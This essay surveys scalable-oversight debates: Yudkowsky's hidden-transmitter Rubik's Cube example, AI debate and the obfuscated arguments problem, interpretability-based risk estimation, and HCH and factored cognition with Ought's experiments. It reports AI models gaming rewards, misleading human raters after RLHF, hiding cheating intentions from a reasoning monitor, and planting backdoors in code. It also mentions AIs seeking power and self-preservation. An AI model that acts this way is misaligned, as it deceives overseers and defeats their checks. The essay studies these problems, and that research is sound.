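Yudkowsky's main illustration is a program that solves Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Suppose a buyer trains an AI to write a cube-solving program. The buyer can run each attempt on ten thousand scrambled cubes and score it by how many it solves and in how few moves. Yudkowsky calls this easily tested property X. The buyer wants a program optimized for X and nothing else, but no number of test cubes can measure that, because a program with a hidden transmitter gets the same score as one without.

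The buyer could put a radio receiver next to the computer to catch phone signals, but the receiver would miss a program that opens a hole in the computer's security or changes its behaviour after a certain date. Each of these side effects is another Y, and the buyer can only test for those somebody has thought of.

In his critique on MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky concluded that a careless team competing with a careful one can write a test for X and let training run, while the careful team has to solve new basic problems before it can trust the result. He thought it very plausible that this difficulty and others like it would together add two years to the careful team's work, though he did not call the problems unsolvable.

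Christiano described the problem slightly differently. He replied that training on a test for X optimizes the AI only for X, because the score does not reward phone signals. But a search for AIs that do well on X may find one that also pursues Y, and this AI will choose its outputs to serve both aims. An AI that cared only about its score might write a buggy program, but it would be unlikely to produce a working transmitter by accident. So the example is mostly about an AI that already has another aim to hide, and whether training produces such AIs is a separate dispute.

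A milder form of the problem can arise even when the AI has no hidden aim. When the score is a person's opinion, training favours whatever looks good to that person, including work that is worse than it looks. The overseer then has to detect ordinary mistakes that happen to be persuasive.

### Consequences that nobody can trace

Yudkowsky broadened the argument in 2022. A cube-solving program runs on one computer, but a very capable AI might produce a chemical process or a plan for a whole industry, and the consequences of such outputs depend on a world that nobody fully understands. The AI also considers options that people never think of. He argued that if people need a superhuman AI to find a plan, the plan must rely on knowledge they lack. If they could trace all the plan's effects in advance, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field.

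He compared the situation to showing thirteenth-century people the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every pipe and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they have never heard of. They would be no better at noticing that a similar design did something harmful.

Yudkowsky also thought that human raters were a weak point. They make predictable errors, and an AI that predicts their ratings as well as possible will learn the errors along with the preferences. If it then looks for the outputs with the highest ratings, it will tend to find cases where the raters are wrong. A sufficiently capable AI could also choose what it shows the raters in order to deceive them. He concluded that no output is both powerful enough to stop other people from building unsafe AI and simple enough for people to check before they use it.

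This argument shows that people can't fully understand a superhuman plan, but checking something often takes less than full understanding. A doctor can reasonably prescribe a drug that did well in a trial of ten thousand patients, even if nobody knows how it works. However, a drug doesn't behave better because it is in a trial, and a bad one harms only some of the patients in it. The dispute is about which partial checks still work when the system being tested may be trying to pass and even one failure may be unacceptable.

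### Where checking is easier than doing

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in far less than a second, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. Someone who receives the two primes from an untrusted stranger can check them at once, without knowing how the stranger found them.

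A machine-checked proof has the same advantage on a much larger scale. Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 478* how Irving's organization, Resolution, used AI agents to write a formal proof of the resolution of singularities, a major theorem of geometry. One researcher worked with the agents on a 112-page plan, then put an agent in charge of carrying it out. In about a week, using roughly $135,000 of computation, the agents wrote about 600,000 lines in the proof language Lean. Someone reading one line every five seconds for forty hours a week would need about five months to read them all.

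Nobody has to read every step of a formal proof, because a small program can check that each one follows from the rules. The author's intentions don't affect whether a proof is valid, so the program applies the same test to proofs by a mathematician and by a hostile AI. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof, because an AI could prove something that only resembles the intended theorem.

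The X-and-only-X problem also arises in proofs about programs. A proof that a program solves every Rubik's Cube does not rule out a transmitter unless the statement being proved also excludes one. A proof that an AI will do nothing catastrophic would need a precise definition of "catastrophic", which nobody has.

A research plan with delayed effects has no such checker. Suppose an AI proposes a ten-year programme to develop a malaria vaccine. Reviewers can check the budget, the statistics and whether the cited trials exist. They are much less likely to notice that the plan drops the most promising approach in its second year, or that the vaccine will cause a rare illness nine years later. If the programme fails, they may never learn whether the plan was bad or the problem was harder than anyone thought.

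Waiting for results provides too little feedback. Suppose one AI's plans succeed 30 per cent of the time and another's succeed 20 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a funder would have to carry out nearly 300 plans from each to have a good chance of telling them apart. In practice the funder would reward the plan that its reviewers found most convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong work that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The result for programs is worrying because people tend to think code is easy to check.

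The reply is strong for tasks that are easier to check than to do. But Christiano originally wanted amplification in order to train AI for work such as economic policy, which is much more like the vaccine plan than like the proof.

### Keeping the overseer ahead

In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving used Go to explain why a fixed overseer fails. If developers train a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength, it quickly learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, noticed that his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents. He said this pattern is general, and that if developers optimize for long enough against a reward of limited quality, the system gets good at the reward and bad at the real task.

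Christiano replies that amplification improves the overseer along with the model in each round. This answers the Go example only if the overseer improves at finding faults at least as fast as the model improves at producing work with hidden faults. A person with a thousand assistants still needs some way of using them to find the flaws in a plan that looks good to all of them.

### Debate between AIs

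Debate is one way to use AI assistants for this purpose. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a version in which two AIs argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which made the better case. Training rewards the winner. The designers hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one, in which case the best way to win is to tell the truth and point out the opponent's errors.

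Irving and his co-authors used the example of choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The user only has to follow one line of argument to a fact they can check, rather than compare everything about the two places.

A board game shows how much work debate can save a judge. If each player has 30 possible moves on every turn and the game lasts 40 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ ways it could go, and a judge who knows only the rules could not work out who should win. But if one debater claims that White can force a win and the other denies it, they can play the game. The judge only has to watch 40 moves, and if both debaters play perfectly, the result shows which of them was right.

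In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who reads a single written solution can settle the problems in a class called NP. Irving and his co-authors showed that the same judge, watching a debate between perfect players, can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains NP, is probably much larger, and includes working out who wins many kinds of game.

The result assumes perfect players. A real AI might be far better than its judge and still be unable to find the winning reply to a false argument.

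### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people in place of AIs. According to 80,000 Hours, her debaters argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the context. Barnes and her colleagues repeatedly found a way for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block it, until they found one they could not block.

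Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument for the wrong answer, with a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say that the argument was vague and probably wrong somewhere, but the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it. The judge could not tell this exchange from one in which the argument was sound and the opponent had run out of objections.

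Prime numbers provide an example. Let N be the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime because no number between 2 and the square root of N divides it. The debater splits this range into a thousand sections and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that one is false, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it. If the honest debater does pick it, the dishonest debater splits that section into a thousand more.

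In this case the honest debater could teach the judge the quick test, but many real questions have no such shortcut. Irving said that amplification and other methods in which AI helps supervise AI also have a good chance of running into this problem once they go beyond what people can reliably supervise. For example, an amplified overseer who splits the question about N in the same way will get a thousand reassuring answers from assistants who have not found a factor.

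The problem arises whenever an AI is better at building a case for a claim than at finding what is wrong with it, even if the AI isn't malicious and the overseer is intelligent. It is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's objection because it explains how a team of AIs may fail to expose a bad plan even if half of them are honestly trying to.

### A prover and an estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover may then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question a person can judge.

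In the example of the thousand sections, the estimator cannot identify the one that contains the factor, so it gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being clear. If the judge treats these chances as independent, the chance that all the sections are clear is about 37 per cent, which is too low to establish the prover's claim. The prover won the old debate because it could not identify the section either, but now it would have to show that some of the probabilities are wrong. It cannot do that without locating the factor, because one section in a thousand does contain a factor and 99.9 per cent is therefore right on average.

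The same rules can defeat an honest prover. Suppose that N is prime and all thousand claims are true. The estimator may still assign each one a probability of 99.9 per cent. Each estimate is too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is hard to demonstrate, but together these errors lower the probability of the conclusion from 100 to 37 per cent.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore assume that the honest prover can give a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For example, an argument from the majority of a thousand independent measurements is stable, but a chain of a thousand steps that must all be correct is not. With this assumption, they prove that the honest side can win using about as much computation as its opponent, whereas in the older forms of debate it might have needed vastly more.

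In an online comment, Irving gave the requirements as stability, compactness and "A-provability", which means that the prover, Alice, knows how to answer the claims correctly. He explained that stability alone would be too easy to satisfy in theory, because a mathematician can rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that spreads the evidence over so many values that no single one matters much. The resulting argument is stable but useless if Alice can't work out the values.

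Whether the method helps therefore depends on how many important truths have stable arguments that an AI can find. Mathematical proofs are usually chains, though a machine can check those anyway. The case for a vaccine plan might be stable if it used many separate kinds of evidence, or unstable if it depended on one long forecast. Nobody has shown which kind of argument is more common in the work people would want superhuman AI to do. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026, after the prover-estimator result, that "we don't have a good solution to this problem".

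In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. Besides a solution to obfuscated arguments, they listed good human input and guarantees about exploration (assurance that training has tried enough strategies and that the AI is not holding back a better one). They argued that with all of these, debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI a training signal that rewards what people want, and that continued training would then make the AI aligned enough for low-stakes uses. They did not extend this conclusion to a single irreversible decision.

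### What the experiments have found

Early experiments gave mixed but mostly encouraging results. Researchers usually tested debate on reading comprehension, with debaters who could see a story and a judge who could not. Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent.

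Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate still did better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The results of the reading experiments may therefore not carry over to overseeing a superhuman AI. A judge who has not seen a story lacks facts that a debater can supply by quoting it, whereas the overseer of a superhuman AI may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

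More recent work has tested judges with strong opinions and overseers much weaker than the systems they oversee. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to assess claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or advice from one AI. People with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 per cent more accurate after a debate than after advice from one AI. Sceptics who started out wrong also improved, but only by 4.7 per cent.

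In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied chains in which a trusted weak model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, much as in Christiano's scheme. They had models of different strengths play four games that represent oversight, and used the results to estimate how often the best chain would succeed. They measured the gap between the first overseer and the final system in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden liars), and 10 per cent when the overseer had to find a back door hidden in code. The estimated rates were lower for larger gaps.

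The back-door result is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program, and it supports his argument. It used outdated models in games that greatly simplify real oversight, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But a method that depends on repeating the same step many times needs a much higher success rate at each step than these.

Irving has said that the experiments since Barnes's have been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more debates with human participants and question sets designed to elicit such arguments. Models are also still poor debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial debate, while people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Good results from short debates on easy material are therefore weak evidence about long debates between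 superhuman AIs, and bad results are weak evidence too, since better debaters might do better.

In his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that his team at Anthropic had spent much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. He reported that they "haven't really made much progress". He was not sure why, but his best guess was that reasoning did not help on the fuzzy tasks for which his team had reliable answers, so methods based on reasoning had nothing to add.

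If this guess is right, the experiments have a problem as well as the methods. To measure how well an overseer judges, researchers need tasks whose answers they already know. The tasks that matter most are those where nobody knows the answer, and help that improves an overseer's judgment on the first kind may not improve it on the second. Leike wrote that once people no longer understand what models do, improving them will feel like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

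One reader of the essay doubted that developers could separate fuzzy tasks from clear ones. Someone who writes code for an experiment constantly makes small judgements about how to organize it, which results to plot and which patterns to examine further. A test can confirm that the code runs, but these judgements occur throughout the work, and checking them all is impractical.

Leike remained optimistic, more so than ever. He had seen simple training methods remove much of the bad behaviour of earlier models, and he thought people could follow the work of an AI that does alignment research at about their own level. His optimism depends on avoiding direct judgement of superhuman work for as long as possible, and leaving that problem to AIs whose research people can still check.

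### Looking inside the model

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work from the outside might do better by examining how the AI produced it. This is Christiano's informed oversight, his most direct answer to the problem of the hidden transmitter. The cube-solving program may look harmless, but the AI's internal computation should contain some trace of the work that went into the transmitter.

His Alignment Research Center is now working on a mathematical version of this idea. Winer (2026) gives his own account of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would detect structure in a model as training adds it, and use that structure to improve an estimate of how the model behaves. They would make this estimate from the model's internal workings instead of from trial runs. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, they could estimate the probability of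 a catastrophic failure, then train the model to lower that estimate.

The advantage over ordinary testing is greatest for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will find no failure 99.9 per cent of the time. Winer hopes to infer the rate of such failures from the learned algorithm, even if nobody has seen one. This would help with the hidden transmitter and the problem of a single fatal mistake. But he presents this pipeline as a hope, and the first thing he lists as still needed is estimators that work for a wide range of computations.

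An objection Yudkowsky made in 2022 applies to the last step of the plan. He argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. Similarly, training a model to lower its estimated risk may reduce the risk, or it may produce a model whose risk the method underestimates. A method that is accurate for ordinary models may not be accurate for models that training has selected for looking safe.

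Researchers at OpenAI saw something like this in written reasoning, the notes a model produces before its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the notes and lowered the score when it found signs of cheating. Under strong pressure of this kind, the first model learned to write notes that hid its intentions, and it still cheated often. Anyone who read only the notes would have thought the model had improved much more than it had.

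Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. In October 2026 Google reported that penalizing openly discussed shortcuts had made unmentioned ones more common. Leaving the written reasoning alone keeps it useful for observing the model, but developers then cannot use it directly to train bad behaviour away. Written reasoning is also easier to change than the computation behind it, since a model can leave something out of its reasoning and still do it. Winer's estimates would depend on the computation itself, so these results do not show that the estimates would fail. But they show that testing such an estimate for accuracy on other models is not enough, and that researchers should also test it on models trained to lower it.

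### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving began their August 2026 debate by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject. According to gustaf, they showed how much they disagreed by how high they held their hands. Yudkowsky's opening claim about the limits of current human institutions also covered institutions that closely resemble them, so it was more than a complaint about particular companies' policies. They then discussed how Resolution's research might make a difference, followed by an in-depth discussion of scalable oversight.

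In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving concedes the basic argument that an AI with almost any long-term plan will have reasons to gather power and preserve itself. He expects a sharp change when AI passes human level, and points out that all the reassuring evidence comes from models that are still below it in many ways. He says of using models to help supervise themselves that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". Researchers cannot yet prove that these methods would work, even in a simplified mathematical setting.

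Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether people can find the obstacles in advance. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that many of the problems of superhuman AI will not appear in weaker systems, so researchers would have to foresee them, reproduce them safely and find solutions that still work later. Irving thinks this is possible for at least some problems. Researchers can design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect, or write down a mathematical model of a superhuman AI and find out which oversight methods fail in it. Resolution, whose research areas include agent foundations, is putting much of its effort into theory, partly because a machine can check proofs, which lets AI do more of the work safely.

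The history of obfuscated arguments gives each of them some support. Barnes found the problem in experiments with human debaters, when no AI could have debated physics well, so a safe experiment did reveal an obstacle that is likely to matter for superhuman AI. But six years later, researchers still have only a partial answer, which depends on an untested assumption. Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that this is one problem among many, and that the others may be harder to find.

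For Irving, success would be a result that identifies an obstacle and shows, by proof or a small experiment, that one training method overcomes it while another fails. AI companies could then try the better method on their own systems. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept any method that gave good reason to believe that an AI powerful enough to protect the world would leave survivors, even if the method was imperfect and had no mathematical guarantee.

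In 2018 Christiano had almost ruled out a tenfold slowdown for an aligned system. Irving thinks the methods that work may well be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that a method two to ten times slower might be usable if governments arranged a temporary pause. He told his interviewer that the right time to slow down was "now".

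## Can hard thinking be split into small safe parts?

Amplification and debate both save effort by showing each person or model only a small part of a large question. They therefore depend on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking in many small pieces, each of which makes sense without the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an overview from a research organization that tested Christiano's ideas, starts with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is long enough to look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person then gets 100 assistants who are copies of them. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the answer comes back at once. If every assistant has 100 assistants too, and so on for five levels, the group contains about ten billion people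 and does about 288,000 years of thinking.

Christiano needs such groups to be able to do the work that people would otherwise give to a superhuman AI, and he needs that work to serve their members' good intentions. Either could be true without the other. Ten billion clerks might design an excellent weapon without any of them knowing it, while a group of equally many kind people might do no harm but never invent anything.

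### People who consult copies of themselves

Christiano calls the idealized version of such a group HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Yudkowsky suggested the self-containing abbreviation. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a perfect copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end:

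HCH(q) = the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can put other questions to HCH.

In 2016 Christiano thought this was the best available way to define what a person would conclude after as much reflection as they wanted. Nobody can build it, because no machine imitates a person perfectly. A practical version uses a program that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the program's own predictions. This version can't be more capable than the program, and Christiano guessed that it would be less capable, though he wasn't sure. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

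Each worker gets little time because developers need many recorded examples of people at work. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each worker would live for only one day, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Before writing his 2018 critique on MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large group of this kind would look like before training compressed it into one fast model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers, without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky named this the Chinese Room Bureaucracy and reported that Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

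The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an enormous book of rules. Messages in Chinese come in, and the person follows the rules to write replies that a Chinese speaker would find sensible. Searle argued that a computer could produce the right answers without understanding them. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, that if the room as a whole understands Chinese but the person inside does not, then the person has no influence over the content of the replies. For example, if a reply orders a meal, the order will not reflect the person's taste in food.

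He argued that the same is true of moral values. Suppose a thousand decent people add and copy numbers for a calculation that designs a poison. Their employer lets them change a number whenever their conscience demands it, but this doesn't help because none of them knows what the numbers mean or which ones to change. People can apply their values only to things they understand, so if the group understands something that none of its members do, nobody can apply their values to it.

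Another critic reached a similar conclusion by considering a single worker. An AI told to drive someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon on the way. The right choice depends on whether it is a common pigeon in a city with too many of them or the last male passenger pigeon. The designers could give every worker the full background of every task, but then the tasks would no longer be small. Or they could write down all the relevant trade-offs in advance, but to do that they would already have to have solved much of the alignment problem.

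Christiano relied on keeping harmful optimization out of every step, and did not claim that good parts make a good whole. Readers discussed a similar idea, which they called an honesty criterion, in the comments on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans's account of a factored cognition experiment. Under this criterion, each worker puts all its effort into its own question, and all messages are in plain English where an operator can read them. An inspector could then find out what the group was doing by following its messages, because no worker would set up a secret organization inside it without being asked.

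This lets someone outside the group apply their values to its work, which partly answers Yudkowsky. But the inspector still has to understand a plan from its fragments, and a million readable messages may add up to something no person can follow. One reader also warned that training does not produce such workers by default. In ordinary organizations, people want their own departments to look good and tend to say what the boss wants to hear.

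### Inventing a method that nobody understands

Yudkowsky also doubted that the group would be capable enough. Christiano had challenged him to name a problem it could not solve. In reply, Yudkowsky described a group of intelligent workers who each live for one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

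Ordinary gradient descent chooses each step using only how steeply a network's error falls as its adjustable numbers change. Hessian-free optimization also uses the curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes, to choose a better direction and distance. The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers, so the method never builds the table and calculates only its effect along a few chosen directions.

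Yudkowsky knew that researchers no longer used this method much. He chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. A teacher can explain curvature by comparing it to acceleration, but he thought no such comparison would let someone without calculus use the whole method in an engineering design, let alone invent it.

People can follow a procedure without understanding it. To find the slope of x³ at x = 2, one worker can cube 2.001 and get 8.012006, another can subtract 8, and a third can divide the result by 0.001 and get about 12. None of them needs to know what a slope is. But somebody had to invent the procedure and see that it was useful, which Yudkowsky thought his workers could not do.

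He saw two ways the group might succeed anyway, and both worried him. The workers might carry out the steps of a computer program that is itself a powerful AI. He compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate the computer. Or the group might search through many ideas and keep the ones its members approved of most. If that search became much more intelligent than the workers, he expected it to manipulate them.

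Christiano could reply that after enough rounds of distillation, a worker's assistants might know calculus from the start of the day, which would make the task much easier. But the person asking the questions would still know only algebra, and would have to trust answers about something they could not understand. Making the assistants more capable would not by itself solve the problem of whose values guide the work.

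Christiano's own answer was to "run the experiment", though not with Hessian-free optimization, because inventing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. He thought he could get groups to do things that looked even harder to him, but he wanted to know in advance what Yudkowsky would count as harder. Otherwise a success would not change either man's mind.

### A measure of winning

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison between amplification and AlphaGo, whose network learns from the results of its own searches. The rules of Go determine who has won, so if the network starts to favor bad moves, the program loses games and training corrects it.

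He contrasted this with an imaginary network that chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps. Starting from that state, the engineer runs the original network for another 200 steps and trains on the result, and so on. Each round saves time. But if the original network stops improving after 500 steps, later rounds can only reproduce its final choices more quickly. The engineer cannot tell from this procedure whether a move is any good, because the only standard is the network's own choices.

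Yudkowsky argued that amplification can work only if the people in it could become very intelligent given unlimited time. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time.

Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do nice things. But the proposal seemed to use workers who lived for a day and might be less intelligent than the average person. He was not sure that one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

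This disagreement is partly about history. People went from stone tools to calculus without a more intelligent teacher, which supports Christiano. But they lived for decades, learned from long apprenticeships, and constantly tested their ideas against the world. When a bridge fell down, its builders learned something they could not have learned from discussion alone. HCH as Christiano defined it has no such tests unless someone adds them.

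### One problem that will not split

In 2022 John Wentworth argued that general factorization would fail, in what he called an uncharitable and intentionally one-sided rant. He renamed HCH the Infinite Bureaucracy. Its supporters expect it to work better than a real bureaucracy because its members all want to help, but Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who want to help too. He thought large organizations lack people who can coordinate the work and good ways for specialists to pass knowledge to each other.

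Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. She knows roughly what she wants but little about the law, and her lawyer doesn't know her business. They can talk for hours and still produce a worse contract than a business owner who had also trained as a lawyer would. Wentworth had seen the same problem between product designers and programmers, and between mortgage sellers and their customers. Businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve it for centuries, but he saw no good general solution.

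One reader had designed complex hardware in teams of about ten. The members had to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understood much of the whole project. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, or to discover that the customer did not need what the team had thought. The reader expected that the project would collapse if the team were replaced with a hundred people, each working a tenth as long.

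Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, as it does in factories and competitive markets, and that 100 people can do more in a month than one person. He questioned whether they can do so when nobody is allowed to do a large part of the work alone. An alignment plan has to split every essential problem that comes up, including problems inside other problems. A single problem that people cannot split without missing something important may ruin the result. If a project had 200 essential problems, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them would split well would be only 13 per cent.

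This argument is strongest if the group has no other way to handle a difficult part. In practice, developers might give that part to one person for a month, or to a more capable model. The hardest work would then lack the assurance that comes from using small, well-understood pieces.

Wentworth also described how well-meaning people working in a tree could deceive themselves. A worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question and argues instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next person passes it up, whether or not it is correct. A large enough tree will generate many such messages, and the most persuasive will reach the top. The tree therefore selects for persuasiveness without anyone intending it, which is the kind of optimization pressure that Christiano needs to keep out.

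### Copies without politics

Wei Dai shared some of Wentworth's doubts about HCH but not his confidence in the analogy with real organizations. Economists attribute much of the waste in companies to people wanting different things. Copies of one person with a shared task would not fight over money or credit, and HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour. Dai asked why the problems of companies would persist under those conditions.

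Wentworth answered that it is hard to work out whose contribution made a project succeed or fail, even if nobody is lying about it. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared the same aims but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another reader described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They saved much of that time by putting a price on each unit of infection risk and letting everyone decide for themselves, because the price conveyed information that took even honest people a long time to share.

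Rohin Shah argued that an organization made up of copies of one AI model could use much more sophisticated procedures than a human organization can. Every human employee has to learn the procedures, so training a thousand people costs about a thousand times as much as training one, but developers would need to teach the AI model only once. Shah also noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) workers, which might use strategies that no human organization has tried.

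Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but thought that amplification proposals should then describe those procedures in much more detail, and that researchers should test them on people. He was not persuaded that larger numbers would help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He thought a group of copies of himself would do fairly well, mainly because the copies would refuse to form a bureaucracy and would work in a few small teams. He was also more hopeful about a group that could run real experiments, which would give it something like AlphaGo's external measure of winning.

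### Ought's experiments with people

Ought and its collaborators tested these ideas on people before language models could do the work. In the relay experiment, which Ben Goldhaber led from September to November 2018, volunteers solved mathematical programming puzzles. One of the easier puzzles was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed a page of notes and the unfinished code to someone new, until somebody got the right answer. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

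Buck Shlegeris, who came up with the game, had suggested a harder puzzle about cube numbers that he expected to solve alone in about five hours. Shah predicted that splitting it into ten-minute turns would make it take at least 50 times as long, requiring about 1,500 players. He rejected his first intuition, that they would never finish unless one of them could solve the whole puzzle in ten minutes, because players might develop clever strategies he had not pictured. He expected developing them to take a long time.

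Goldhaber and Evans reported that 103 programmers attempted 40 puzzles and solved four. The 41 players in the longest chain made good progress but left one wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. Another chain's answer was off by only one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step. Turns went much better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

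The notes mattered so much because they affected how much of each player's ten minutes was left for useful work. If a puzzle needs an hour of useful work and each player spends eight minutes reading, 30 players can finish it in five hours. If reading takes all ten minutes, they can't finish it, however many players there are.

The experiment is weaker evidence against factored cognition than four out of 40 suggests. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so many chains stopped before anyone could fairly expect an answer. The players were also new to the game and had little chance to develop good procedures. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay. The players were skilled programmers who could read the original puzzle, so the experiment did not test people who lacked the necessary concepts.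 It also did not test a tree in which each worker sees only one subproblem.

Ought then built software for such trees, and later changed the task from finding answers to checking them. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

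Participants made 2,722 judgements across the 49 arguments. Without an argument, they did no better than chance. With the largest arguments and the most favourable rules for combining the judges' estimates, the group judged 69 per cent of the claims correctly. It accepted only 42 per cent of the true claims, but 91 per cent of the claims it accepted were true. Ought chose these rules after seeing the results. Under another reasonable set of rules, the group was right 59 per cent of the time, while someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

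Some of the mistakes illustrate Wentworth's complaint on a very small scale, because they show what a worker loses by seeing only one piece. One false claim said that a film was about a group of high-school activists. It looked plausible because the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, partly because one of them had graduated from college. But this evidence was too scattered for the second expert to fit into a short quotation. In other cases the judges did not notice that an argument had left out the most important evidence.

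Ought expected larger trees to help and proposed letting critics explain in their own words what was missing, but it had not yet tested either change. Even this experiment depended on experts who had read and understood the entire review. An amplified system for superhuman work would have to do without anyone who understood the whole task.

Defenders of the research point out that Ought deliberately chose hard cases and did not expect a few people without special tools to succeed. Its failures are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but experiments with people have not given it much support either. Wentworth recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed. Christiano said he would return to more foundational research, and by 2022 Wentworth thought he had mostly done so.

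### A million small steps

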